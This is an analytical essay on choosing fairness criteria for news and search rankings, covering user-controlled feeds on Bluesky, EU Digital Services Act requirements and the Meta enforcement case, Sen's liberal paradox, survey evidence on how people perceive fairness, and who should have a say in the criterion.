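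Three users who disagree about fairness may not need to agree on a criterion, because an operator can change one reader's page without changing anyone else's. Other disputes need a common answer because people have to share the result. For example, a town cannot close its hospital for only some residents.

Personal settings also avoid several problems with collective decisions. Without a vote, there is no majority cycle and no agenda to manipulate. The operator does not have to compare how strongly different people feel, and a user who regrets a choice can reverse it the same day.

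Supporters also appeal to the freedom to seek information. Fabbri (2026) reports in *Ineffective by design* that an Amsterdam court, in a 2025 case about Facebook and Instagram, held that users' freedom to choose a recommendation system is "fundamental to the exercise of freedom of information gathering". If users don't choose, the company usually chooses for them. In presenting MySky, DiResta and Kramer argue that no algorithm is free of values, so a platform that offers no controls has already chosen values for its users.

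### Controls that people can use now

MySky runs on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply feeds. MySky's settings panel follows the three stages of a typical recommender. In the first stage, the system gathers candidate posts. Users set sliders for how many of these should be posts from accounts they follow, posts those accounts liked, posts from authors and on topics they have liked before, and popular posts. Raising one slider lowers the others.

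In the second stage, MySky scores each post for engagement, meaning how likely the user is to like, share or comment on it, and for constructive qualities such as reasoned argument, curiosity and respect. The two scores have equal weight unless the user changes the weights. The third stage penalizes repeated authors and topics. Another panel shows how each component affected a post's position. According to AT Protocol's *MySky*, the feed had more than 60,000 daily users in September 2026.

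None of these sliders sets a share of exposure for a group of outlets. The penalty for repeated authors comes closest, because it spreads attention over more accounts. The developers also plan to let users describe their ideal feed in words, which a language model would use to score posts. A user could then ask for more local reporting, but scoring local articles higher would not guarantee local outlets half of the exposure.

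Bluesky users can also choose a feed that someone else has designed. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a feed of academic papers, explains that when a user opens such a feed, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to the feed's own software, which returns a ranked list of posts. A group of local newspapers could publish an equal-shares feed this way, and readers could adopt it without anyone else's agreement.

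Some feeds already reflect a view of who deserves attention. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, interviewed 24 feed creators and two developers of feed-building tools. One creator runs an art feed that features artists with few followers, and another accepts news only from organizations on a vetted list.

These services depend heavily on volunteers. Zhou and colleagues found that creators are mostly unpaid hobbyists and lack the detailed data that Bluesky has about how people use their feeds. Most feeds simply match keywords. A volunteer could build an equal-shares feed from a list of outlets, but the relevance criterion needs good relevance scores, which are much harder to produce. Running all of MySky's software independently costs thousands of dollars a month.

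### What EU law requires

Articles 27 and 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act give users some choice over ranking, but less than people sometimes assume. Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, applies to online platforms that use recommender systems. It requires them to:

- explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of these systems and any options users have to change them;
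- include at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance;
- let users select and change their preferred option at any time, if the platform offers several options for the order of items.

The control must be "directly and easily accessible" from the section of the site where the ranking appears. However, Article 27 does not require a platform to offer more than one option.

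Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies only to very large platforms and search engines. They must offer at least one option for each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to assess or predict things about someone, such as their interests. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) describes such an option, roughly, as a version without personalization.

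Neither article requires a choice between definitions of fairness. A search engine could meet Article 38 without ever offering equal shares, by ranking the hospital articles by relevance for everyone and using no personal data. A social network could offer a chronological feed. Meta's *User Control* says Meta does this for posts from accounts a user follows.

A chronological feed is not neutral between providers either. An outlet that posts twice as often gets about twice as many places, so the feed roughly follows the count criterion and shares its weakness. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, warn that chronological feeds reward spam-like behavior. They consider the choice between a platform's usual feed and a chronological one a false one, and recommend that platforms offer several recommender systems, including at least one designed for users' long-term benefit.

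Even the limited choice in the law has been hard to enforce. In October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had broken both articles, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. When users reopened Facebook or Instagram or moved to another section, the app returned them to the profiled feed. The court ordered Meta to preserve users' choices and make the option easier to find.

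Meta changed its apps for most Dutch users in January 2026. In March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Its judgment, *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), did not reconsider whether Meta had broken the law, because Meta had dropped that part of its appeal and planned to contest the point in full proceedings. Fabbri reports that Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

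Outside audits may miss such problems. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) quotes Meta's auditors, who inspected Facebook and concluded that its control was directly and easily accessible, although the Amsterdam court found otherwise. The paper criticizes audits for not checking whether people understand the controls and notice any difference from using them.

### How many people choose, and what

Few people use the controls they have. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports on a workshop with staff from several platforms. Most said that, at most, a few percent of users used ranking controls other than following accounts. One platform had increased use up to tenfold by making controls more visible or prompting people to use them. The report also cites 2022 research estimating that between 1% and 10% of Twitter users opted out of its algorithmic feed.

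Defaults have a large effect on what users choose. The same report quotes an internal Meta document about a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. When the setting was off by default, 0.72% of users turned it on, compared with 35% who left it on when it was on by default. If users chose only according to what they wanted, the two figures would be about the same.

Independent feeds show a similar pattern. Zhou and colleagues collected data on 88,302 Bluesky feeds, of which 49,069 had at least one like. Among those, the median feed had three likes and only 121 had more than 1,000. Likes undercount readers because people can use a feed without liking it, and Bluesky's public data do not show who has viewed or saved one. Still, most of these feeds probably have very small audiences.

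People can be more active in a trial. Slokom and Bellogin (2026), in *Beyond Centralization*, gave 22 people a film recommender for 53 days and let them switch between personalized suggestions and a more varied list. The participants changed their settings 248 times, an average of about 11 times each. Slokom and Bellogin conclude that users preferred personalization, because they clicked on 65.4% of the personalized suggestions and 62.1% of the varied ones. But these click rates don't show how often people chose each mode, and with only 1,867 recommendations in total, chance could easily explain the gap.

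More powerful controls are not always better. *PILOT* (2025) tested a tool for designing Bluesky feeds and found that people switched between methods. They used quick reactions to steer a feed while browsing, and written rules or plain-language instructions to plan it.

A user's choice can also depend on what an earlier ranking showed them. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a seven-week experiment on X. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists and kept following them after switching back. Returning to an old setting may therefore not restore the old feed.

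These controls don't let people choose a definition of fairness, so the evidence doesn't show which one they would choose. Because few people use such controls, the default, which somebody else has chosen, would determine most pages. The option could still be worthwhile, since many people value a right they seldom exercise.

### Personal settings add up

An outlet's exposure is the total over everyone's pages. Suppose 70% of users choose the relevance page, which gives local outlets 24.7% of the exposure, and 30% choose the equal-shares page, which gives them 49.4%. If everyone visits equally often, the local outlets' overall share is

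0.7 × 24.7% + 0.3 × 49.4% = 32.1%.

No user chose this figure. It is about 7 percentage points above the share under the relevance criterion and 18 points below an equal share. It is close to the count criterion's 33.3% only by coincidence.

The total also depends on how often people visit and how many keep the default. The table uses the same 70%/30% split of users, with the same opinions.

| Situation | Local outlets' overall share |
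|---|---|
| Everyone chooses and visits equally often | 32.1% |
| Equal-shares users visit twice as often as the others | 36.1% |
| Relevance users visit twice as often as the others | 29.1% |
| Relevance is the default, and one in ten equal-shares users switches | 25.5% |
| Equal shares is the default, and one in ten relevance users switches | 47.6% |

Someone who visits ten times a day has ten times as much influence on the total as someone who visits once, a weighting few people would choose for a vote. The default matters even more, because changing it moves the local share by 22 points, almost as much as imposing one criterion or the other on everybody.

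Users gain nothing by exaggerating if they care only about their own page, but those who also care about the overall share have a reason to choose a page they consider unfair. Suppose the 30% are count users. If they choose the count page, the overall share is 27.6%. If they choose the equal-shares page instead, it rises to 32.1%, much closer to their target of a third. The relevance users could respond by moving the local articles to ranks 5 and 6 on their own pages, which would lower the overall share to 30.5%. Both groups would then be reading pages they think are wrong in order to offset each other.

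### Sen's liberal paradox

In 1970, Amartya Sen proved that even a small right to decide one's own affairs can conflict with what everybody wants. His result, known as the liberal paradox, applies to two readers who each care what the other sees.

Suppose the relevance user and the equal-shares user live in the town with the hospital, and the town will hold a referendum on the closure. Each wants to read their own preferred page, but cares more that the other reads it, because they think the other will otherwise vote based on a distorted picture. There are four possible combinations of settings.

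| Combination | Relevance user sees | Equal-shares user sees | Relevance user's ranking | Equal-shares user's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | relevance page | relevance page | 1st | 4th |
| B | equal-shares page | relevance page | 2nd | 2nd |
| C | relevance page | equal-shares page | 3rd | 3rd |
| D | equal-shares page | equal-shares page | 4th | 1st |

If both users choose freely, the result is C. Whatever the other sees, the relevance user prefers the relevance page and the equal-shares user prefers the equal-shares page. But both users like B better than C, so each would give up their favorite page if the other did the same.

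No combination satisfies a rule that respects both personal choice and unanimous preference. B fails because the relevance user prefers A and has the right to change their own page. A fails because the equal-shares user prefers C and has the same right. C fails because both users prefer B. D fails because the relevance user would switch to the relevance page, which leads back to C.

Sen's theorem generalizes this. It keeps two of Arrow's conditions, unrestricted domain and unanimity, and adds a minimal right, which gives each of at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options, such as two combinations that differ only in that person's own page. No rule can meet all three conditions. Unlike Arrow's theorem, Sen's does not require independence of irrelevant alternatives or a complete collective ranking, so relaxing those two conditions does not remove the conflict.

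The two readers could agree to swap pages, but each would then gain by quietly switching back. To prevent this, the operator would have to lock their settings, and the readers would have to give up the right that personal settings were supposed to protect, at least for a while.

In this example, local outlets get the same total exposure under B and C, so the readers are arguing about influence over each other, not about fairness to providers. Now suppose both readers want the local press to survive, and would rather both see the equal-shares page than both see the relevance page. But each finds the relevance page more useful and knows that one reader's choice makes little difference to a newspaper. Each therefore chooses relevance whatever the other does, and the local press loses exposure that both wanted it to have. Their settings would suggest that neither cared about local outlets.

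### Acting to change other people's feeds

Many recommenders predict what one person will like from the behavior of similar people, so a click can affect strangers' feeds. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what others were shown. The sample is too small to say how common this is overall, but the behavior does not seem rare.

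Fedorova and colleagues also model what happens when people do this together. In their model, most users like popular items, a minority likes niche ones, and the system can learn only the strongest patterns in everyone's ratings, so it misses the minority's tastes and shows them popular items. If enough majority users deliberately interact with a niche item, the system can detect the minority's tastes and give them better recommendations. But if the boost is too strong, the system wrongly treats these majority users as members of the minority.

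The researchers tested the idea on data from Goodreads, a site where people record and review books. They trained one recommender on readers' real behavior and three others on altered data. In the altered data, 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books also interacted with ten niche books and their authors. Recommendations for the readers who wanted those niche books could improve considerably with little loss of overall accuracy. A real campaign would rarely persuade such a large share of readers, so although the test shows that the method can work, it gives less evidence about how often it would.

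Platform staff at the 2024 workshop said that users also report or block content strategically to push it down in other people's feeds. Some platforms limit how much these signals count, or give less weight to users they do not trust. Either way, the operator has to decide which attempts to influence what others see are legitimate.

### Whether readers have a claim over one another's feeds

Defenders of personal choice can reply that people have no claim over what others read. The philosopher Robert Nozick answered Sen in a similar way in 1974, arguing that rights settle some matters in advance and that collective preferences can rank only the options that remain. On this view, each reader decides what is on their own page, and the operator has no reason to interfere even if both readers wish to swap pages.

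This is convincing for the two readers who want to manage each other's opinions, but less so for the two who want a local press. Those two want to keep something that both value and neither can support alone, not to control each other's reading. People in that position often agree to a common rule, as they do when they pay taxes for a library.

The reply also has a consequence for providers that its supporters may not intend. If readers have no claim over other people's feeds, an equal-shares user whose own page gives local outlets 49.4% cannot object when everyone else's gives them 22.5%. Equal shares then becomes a preference about what to read, like a preference for sport, rather than a view about what outlets deserve. The three users would stop disagreeing only because they had dropped their original question without settling it.

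Outlets might still have claims against the operator. A newspaper cannot demand that anyone read it, but it can reasonably object if the operator ignores readers' settings or leaves out an option that would help the paper. It can also object to the default, which affects it far more than the other options do because most users never change their settings.

An operator could try to respect both kinds of claim by following every personal choice and adjusting the default to reach an overall target. Suppose 7% of users choose relevance, 3% choose equal shares and 90% choose nothing. To give local outlets a third of all exposure, the default pages would need to give them 33.5% on average. But if another 10% of users switched from the default to equal shares to help the local press, the operator would lower local outlets' share of the default pages to 31.5%, and those outlets would gain nothing.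 Users would control what they read but not how much exposure outlets received, and someone would still have to choose the target.

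## How far users disagree, and how stable their views are

The three users of the hospital page have fixed and opposing ideas of fairness, but real users may not. If most users would accept the same criterion once someone explained it, an operator could adopt it as a standard or hold a vote that left few people unhappy. If users hold firm and conflicting views, keeping several definitions or offering personal settings seems better. If many would answer differently next week, any method that starts by asking users what they want relies on unreliable data.

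Most surveys of what people consider fair concern jobs, loans or awards, so they are only indirect evidence about news pages.

### Four metrics in four countries

Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) questioned 1,000 people in each of China, France, Japan and the United States about four fairness metrics. Three of the metrics roughly match the criteria for the hospital page.

| Metric | What a fair selection requires | Nearest ranking criterion |
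|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | the same number of people from each group | equal shares |
| Equal ratios (demographic parity) | the same proportion of each group's candidates | count |
| Equal opportunity | the same proportion of each group's qualified candidates | relevance |
| Equalized odds | the same as equal opportunity, plus the same proportion of each group's unqualified candidates | no close match |

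Suppose 60 men and 30 women apply for sales jobs, and 30 of the men and 20 of the women would sell well. Equal numbers means hiring as many women as men, while equal ratios means hiring twice as many men as women. Under equal opportunity, a company that hires 15 of the 30 men who would sell well must hire 10 of the 20 women who would. Equalized odds also applies this rule to applicants who would sell poorly, so if the company hires 6 of the 30 such men, it must hire 2 of the 10 such women.

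Participants chose the metric they thought most appropriate for hiring salespeople, for giving awards to employees, and for a school art prize where artists' children might have had help at home. They could also say they would use a different rule. Before choosing, they read explanations of the metrics and answered eight test questions. Sasaki and colleagues kept only people who got at least four right, which left 1,533 of the 4,000.

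| Country | People who passed the test, out of 1,000 | Leading metric | Same choice in all three scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 512 | equalized odds | 37.2% |
| France | 241 | equal numbers | 34.6% |
| Japan | 496 | equal opportunity | 40.1% |
| United States | 284 | equal opportunity | 30.3% |

People's favorite metric varied more by country than by gender or religion, although in China it also depended on the scenario. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that people in France may favor equal numbers because they are used to employment policies that aim for balanced numbers. But they add that people might also have picked equal numbers because it is the easiest metric to understand, or because it came first in the list and they were answering carelessly.

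The test could not rule out careless answers. Each question had four options, so someone guessing at random would get at least four of the eight questions right about 11% of the time. If everyone who failed in France was guessing, roughly 100 of the 241 who passed may have passed by luck. The English questionnaire, as printed, also explains equal ratios in the same words as equal numbers, which may have confused some Americans.

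The last column of the table suggests that many people were not choosing at random. If they had picked among the four metrics with equal probability each time, only about 6% would have made the same choice in all three scenarios. (The researchers say they analyzed only people who passed the test, but 37.2% is not a possible share of 512 people, so these figures may include others.)

That 6% is a rough baseline. It falls to 4% if "a different rule" counts as a fifth option, and rises if some metrics are more popular than others. If everyone drew at random from metrics with popularities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, 10% of people would pick the same metric all three times. For 35% to do so by chance, one metric would need about 70% of all choices. A more serious problem is that people made all three choices in one sitting, from a list in the same order, so someone who ticked the first option every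 time would look perfectly consistent. Someone who switched metrics, on the other hand, might have good reasons to use one for hiring and another for an art prize.

Participants also rated how far they agreed with using each metric, and on average they accepted most of them in every scenario. Participants in China, Japan and the United States were slightly less willing to accept equal numbers. Asking people to name one favorite can make disagreement look greater than it is. These ratings suggest that an operator may find it easier to find a metric people can tolerate than one they all prefer, although averages can hide a minority that firmly rejects a metric.

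### A strong pull toward ranking by score

In *Balancing Act*, Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues (2024) asked 480 people in the United States to judge how fairly a fictional school district ranked eight students for scholarships. The top student received $8,000, the next $7,000, and so on down to $1,000. Participants saw each student's grade and group, and rated the ranking from 1 (not fair at all) to 6 (completely fair). The groups were Black and white for some participants, and "purple" and "yellow" for others.

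The researchers built the rankings from two fairness metrics. NDKL measures whether each group of students has its proportional share of the first place, the first two places, the first three and so on, with the most weight on the top of the ranking. ARP compares every pair of students from different groups to measure whether one group ranks higher more often than the other, and it weights all parts of the ranking equally.

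Grades mattered more to participants than either metric. One ranking put all four students from one group above all four from the other, so the first group received $26,000 and the second $10,000. It got the worst possible score on both metrics, but participants rated it among the fairest, and it followed the order of the grades. Participants also tended to prefer rankings that did well on NDKL to those that did well on ARP. With groups of six and two, the NDKL rankings did better in 40 of 64 comparisons and the ARP rankings in 22. Alkhathlan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the NDKL rankings staying closer to the order of the grades.

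Participants' preference for ranking by grades had limits. With two groups of four students, they generally rated the rankings as fairer when all the grades were between 90 and 100 than when they ranged from 60 to 100. Race also affected some ratings. When one ranking that followed the grades favored Black students, 92% of participants rated it positively, compared with 70% when it favored white students.

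Participants could explain their ratings, and their 5,981 distinct comments show a disagreement that is only partly visible in the ratings. Some people thought only merit should count. One was surprised that a student with a barely passing grade ranked above others with grades in the mid-to-high 80s. Other people thought the district should consider poverty, race or the obstacles a student had faced, but wanted it to explain how these factors had changed the ranking.

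If users judged news pages this way, many would want the six hospital articles in order of relevance, which none of the three users in the example wants. However, the researchers described the awards as merit scholarships, which encourages people to rank by grade. A grade also records a student's achievement, whereas a relevance score is software's estimate of what readers will find useful. Readers may be less attached to an order based on such scores, which they normally don't see.

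### Older studies with other favorites

Participants in two older studies favored different definitions of fairness. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2019), 200 Americans in one experiment and 1,800 in another judged three ways a loan officer could divide $50,000 between two applicants: giving everything to the applicant with the better repayment rate, splitting the money equally, or dividing it in proportion to their repayment rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, the proportional split is about $31,800 and $18,200.

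Participants generally rated the proportional split, which resembles the relevance criterion, as the fairest. The larger experiment also told people the applicants' race. When one applicant had a much better record, participants rated giving that person all the money as fairer than an equal split, but only if that person was Black. Saxena and colleagues point out that they tested particular divisions of money rather than the definitions behind them. An equal split, for example, fits two of their three definitions.

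Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, inferred people's definitions of fairness from a series of choices. Participants saw two algorithms' predictions about ten imaginary people and said which algorithm was more discriminatory. After up to 20 such comparisons, software estimated which of four definitions best explained each participant's answers. The equal-ratios definition was the best match for 80 of 100 participants when the algorithms predicted crime and for 73 of another 100 when they predicted skin cancer.

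The two algorithms in each pair were equally accurate, so participants' choices between them could not show how much accuracy people would give up for equality. In a separate question, participants gave more weight to accuracy when a mistake could shorten someone's life or lengthen a jail sentence.

| Study | Decision | Favorite | Nearest approach to ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxena and colleagues | dividing a loan | proportional to repayment rates | relevance criterion |
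| Srivastava and colleagues | predicting crime or skin cancer | equal ratios | count criterion |
| Sasaki and colleagues | hiring and awards | different in different countries | equal shares in France, relevance in Japan and the United States |
| Alkhathlan and colleagues | ranking students for scholarships | order of grades | sorting by relevance alone |

People may well apply different principles to different decisions, but the results could also differ because the studies offered different options and asked different questions. The loan study did not include equal ratios as an option, and the study of crime and cancer did not include equal numbers. In the survey by Sasaki and colleagues, which offered the same options in every scenario, the scenario had only a small effect on people's choices.

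### Search results and news feeds

In *Users' Perception of Search Engine Biases and Satisfaction*, Han, Shah and Saelid (2021) took the top ten results from Bing and replaced three of them with lower-ranked results to make the mix of subtopics more even. They gave 111 people 30 seconds to choose between the original and the altered page, and repeated this with up to 20 searches.

People chose Bing's original order in 53.3% of the 2,134 choices. They chose it 56.6% of the time when the changes were in the top five results, and split evenly when the changes were in the bottom five. The preference was therefore weak, and it may be less certain than it appears, because the statistical test treated every choice as independent even though each person made about 19.

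Many participants also seem to have misread the pages. People chose the more varied page 997 times. They explained 404 of those choices by saying that it had more results on the same topic, and only 279 by saying that it had more variety. Han and colleagues suggest that people may not have noticed the added variety or may have had their own ideas of what counts as the same topic. Participants were also choosing the page they preferred, not the one they thought was fairer to the sites on it.

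For *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026), 21 people in three workshops at a Scottish university wrote down what mattered to them in search results. They mentioned relevance 22 times, lack of bias 15 times, accuracy 12 times and user control 9 times, and the groups' answers were very similar.

People who seemed to agree meant different things by "unbiased". Some worried about politics, some about advertising and some about favoritism toward a region. All three hospital users could write "relevant" and "unbiased" on their notes and still disagree about the page. The participants had also just discussed a search for "chemist" whose results lacked diversity, which may have made them think of bias. Fedorova and colleagues asked people in a survey whether platforms promote different users' content fairly. This question has a similar limitation, because two people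 could answer "unfair" for opposite reasons.

Interviews give a better idea of people's reasons. Smith, Fiesler and colleagues (2020) interviewed 30 people, mostly students, for *Exploring User Opinions of Fairness in Recommender Systems*. Participants tended to accept less personalized recommendations to be fairer to providers when they could see that someone might otherwise suffer. One participant thought fairness mattered far more in housing or jobs than in films or songs. Participants were also more willing to do this on a nonprofit's site than on a company's, but nobody wanted to give up personalization entirely. A news reader who learned that a local paper might close could become more sympathetic to equal shares.

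Opinions about news feeds may also depend on what people already read. *Challenges for Diversity-Focussed News Recommender Systems* (Bruns, 2026) summarizes a survey by Pascal Schneiders and Andreas Riedl in which recommenders based on diversity and on popularity had the most support. People who got their news from a narrow range of outlets were the least interested in diversity. Bruns gives no sample size or percentages, so the size of this difference is unclear.

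Users may not notice fairness unless someone points it out. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of research on matching recommendations to a target mix, found only five papers that involved human participants. In one, people reported noticing an improvement in fairness only when the system told them about it.

None of these studies asked readers to choose between equal shares, count and relevance for the same set of articles, or checked whether they would make the same choice a few weeks later. The studies show that many people care about both relevance and bias, but not how many would agree with each user of the hospital page.

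### How often people change their answers

The best evidence on stability comes from a different moral question, which of two patients should receive a kidney. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, put this question to 30 people in one study and 82 in another, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Some pairs of patients appeared repeatedly, with only the order of presentation changed.

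When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals almost never changed their answers. On controversial pairs, people departed from their own usual answer 10% to 18% of the time. They also took longer over these pairs and found them harder. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found similar rates of 6% to 20% among 404 people who completed at least three sessions, again with more changes on difficult cases.

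These rates understate how often two surveys of the same person would conflict. If someone makes their usual choice 86% of the time and varies at random, their answers in the two surveys would differ about 24% of the time.

Some changes may reflect real thought. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, as if they had settled on a simpler rule. Others seemed to change their answers at random, perhaps because they were tired or distracted. An operator should probably follow the considered changes and ignore the random ones, but it may not be possible to distinguish them using the answers alone.

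Random changes in users' answers affect a model of one person's views more than they affect a large survey. Suppose 60% of users really prefer count to relevance, 40% prefer relevance, and everyone gives the wrong answer 14% of the time. A large survey would then show 57% for count, which is still a majority. In a model of one person's views, other people's errors cannot cancel out that person's own. Keswani and colleagues found that models were less accurate for participants whose answers were unstable, and that the prediction errors for these people grew over time.

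Mistaken answers can also look like disagreement. If all users preferred count but answered wrongly 14% of the time, a single survey would show 14% preferring relevance. Errors that all favor the same option are more likely to change the result of a vote. If 52% of users prefer count but one user in ten ticks the first option regardless of preference, and relevance is listed first, count gets only 46.8% and loses.

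Kidney cases involve several facts about two people, whereas a reader could decide once that local outlets should get half the exposure and keep to that. But most readers have not thought about exposure and may have no settled view to report. Discussion can also change people's views, as it did in the deliberative polls.

### Four reasons for different answers

Two people can give different answers because they disagree about what outlets deserve, but also because one misunderstood the question, one stands to gain, or they saw different wording.

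Misunderstanding seems common. More than 60% of the people in the four-country survey failed a test with a pass mark of 50%. Sasaki and colleagues cite earlier research that found equalized odds, the favorite in China, especially hard for non-experts to understand. Some participants may not have been able to tell it from equal opportunity.

Self-interest is harder to detect. Smith and colleagues interviewed one person who had sold goods on Etsy, an online marketplace, and wanted more fairness to sellers. She could have been showing loyalty to other sellers, or selling could have taught her something that other users didn't know. Most of the experiments avoided the issue by using imaginary students, applicants or patients. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that people with a personal stake might have answered differently.

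The form of a question can also affect people's answers. Srivastava and colleagues repeated their test with 20 people per scenario, who had to explain each choice using menus that displayed the figures for every definition. Equal ratios still matched the choices of 17 of 20 people for crime, but only 9 of 20 for skin cancer, compared with 73% before. The researchers consider their result robust, although equal ratios no longer matched a majority for skin cancer. With so few people, chance may explain part of the drop. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) also cites research in which both the process behind AI-generated answers and their presentation affected how fair people thought the answers were.

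### A study that could tell the reasons apart

A better study would show people actual pages and ask the same people for their views several times. POPROX, a news recommender built for research, could be a suitable setting because it sends newsletters to continuing users and gives them a short weekly survey (*What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, 2025).

Researchers could show these users the three versions of the hospital page and ask which treats the outlets most fairly. They could ask separately which page users would most like to read and which ones they could accept. To detect misunderstanding, they could explain the three criteria to a random half of the participants before they answered, then ask everyone which page satisfies each criterion. If the half who received the explanation disagreed less, confusion was probably causing some of the disagreement.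 Researchers could also randomly vary the wording and the order of the options to see how much those affect the answers.

Asking users to choose a criterion on a second page would help to separate principle from loyalty to one group of outlets. On the earlier page, with four local articles and two national ones, count gives local outlets the most exposure and equal shares gives them the least. Someone who believes in a criterion should choose it on both pages, but someone who mainly wants to help one group should switch if a different criterion favors that group on the second page.

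| What guides the user | Choice on the hospital page | Choice on the page with four local articles |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in equal shares | equal shares | equal shares |
| Belief in count | count | count |
| Belief in relevance | relevance | relevance |
| Wish to help local outlets | equal shares | count |
| Wish to help national outlets | relevance | equal shares |

A single switch could be a mistake, so the researchers would repeat both pages over several weeks, changing the articles and the order of the options. People who understood the criteria and kept choosing the same one, regardless of the wording or which outlets gained, would probably be expressing a moral view. If these people still disagreed with one another, more explanation would be unlikely to lead them to agree. If few people were this consistent, the operator would have little reason to rely on a single survey to show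 what users believe.

The study would have weaknesses. People who sign up for a research newsletter may care more about news than most, and answering the same question every few weeks could lead them to form an opinion. The study would also measure only what people believe is fair. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) criticizes research like that of Srivastava and colleagues for assuming that people are good judges of what is fair.

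A reader might want to help local outlets for moral rather than selfish reasons. They might think that local papers deserve extra support because so many have closed, even though this view leads to different criteria on different pages. The researchers would therefore also need to ask people for their reasons, and whether they work for an outlet, subscribe to one or live in the town.

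## Whose views should count

Every way of choosing a fairness criterion depends on an earlier decision about whose views count. A survey requires a list of people to ask, a vote requires a list of voters, and an assembly chosen by lot requires a pool to draw from. In a system with several fairness agents, someone has to choose which groups get an agent. When experts set the standard, only the experts are on the list. Someone has to make this decision before the procedure can start, so the procedure itself cannot settle it.

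### Three choices before the first vote

Some researchers have proposed AI systems that would take their ethics from the combined views of society. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, objects that society has no single combined view. The result depends on three choices that designers must make first:

- standing: whose views to include;
- measurement: how to find out what those views are;
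- aggregation: how to combine them.

Voting rules, averages and the worst-off rule are ways of combining people's views, but whose views are included and how they are measured can matter just as much. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers. They save time by going faster, but the extra pollution harms people outside the car, who have no say. An environmentalist may also drive fast while believing that people should slow down, so a car that copied her driving would behave differently from one that asked for her opinion. Readers' clicks and their stated views of fairness can differ in the same way.

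Baum argues that if an operator used the procedure to settle these questions too, the designers' initial setup would determine the answers. For example, women in the United States and other countries first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Baum concludes that following society's views can at most reduce how far designers impose their own. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) cites this argument and describes an alternative in which people settle on principles through voting, discussion and civic engagement, though someone would still have to decide who takes part.

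People with a stake in the outcome can also try to change whose views are counted. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, the research institute GCRI's summary of a later paper by Baum, warns that people could even try to alter the society whose values a system combines. On a much smaller scale, a newspaper could sign up thousands of loyal readers to a search engine just before the search engine's users voted. The operator could guard against this by counting only people who had used the service for some time.

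### Whether the list itself needs a vote

If the operator writes the list of voters, critics may say that the vote is undemocratic and that users should first vote on who gets to vote. But that earlier vote would need its own list, which would need another vote, and so on without end.

Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, argue that a decision can be democratic even if nobody voted on the rule used to make it. If every such rule needed its own vote, no decision could be democratic. Suppose a monarch, just before giving up power, makes a rule that guarantees everyone a fair chance to argue and vote, and the people then make a unanimous decision under it. Their decision is democratic, even though they never voted on the rule and might have rejected it if asked.

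An operator can therefore write the first list without making the whole process undemocratic, but it still needs a good reason for including some people and leaving out others. Political theorists call the question of who should take part the "boundary problem."

### Users, people affected and people bound by the rules

One principle would include everyone who uses the search engine, and this is the easiest list to draw up. A second would include everyone the ranking affects, and a third would include everyone who has to follow its rules. The table applies the three principles to the search for news about the hospital closure.

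| Group | Uses the search engine? | Affected by the ranking? | Bound by its rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | yes | yes | hardly |
| Outlets | not as outlets | yes | yes |
| People in the articles, such as the hospital's manager | perhaps | yes | no |
| Residents who never use it | no | yes, if the town votes on the closure | no |

Including only users would be simple, but it would leave out people with a lot to lose. The hospital's manager has a strong interest in whether the top article is accurate. Residents who never search for news may lose their hospital because of what their neighbors read. Including only users would also leave out people who stopped using the search engine because they thought it was unfair.

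In *Democratically Binding*, the philosopher Robert Goodin (2011) criticizes a similar habit in politics of accepting whatever group history has produced. If any existing group were as good as any other, nobody could have demanded votes for women or the working class in the name of democracy. Goodin would instead include everyone likely to be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda.

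He thinks a narrower version of this principle would be incoherent. Suppose a small outlet never reaches the first page under the current criterion but would under equal shares. If equal shares wins the vote, the decision affects the outlet, but if the current criterion wins, nothing changes for it. The operator would not know whether the outlet should have had a vote until the vote was over.

Goodin's broader version avoids this problem, but it would ideally let almost everyone in the world vote on almost everything. He argues that including unaffected people does no harm, because they will vote at random and make no difference to the result. This may not hold for an online ballot, because people who don't care can decide a close vote if they tend to tick the first option.

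*Who Should Decide?* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that being affected by a decision is enough to earn a say in it. Candidates for a university post have a lot at stake, but it would be absurd to let them vote on whom to hire. Outlets competing for the top of a page are in a similar position. The comparison works less well for the choice of a fairness criterion, because a criterion is a general rule, like a law on hiring, and job candidates can help to choose those laws as citizens.

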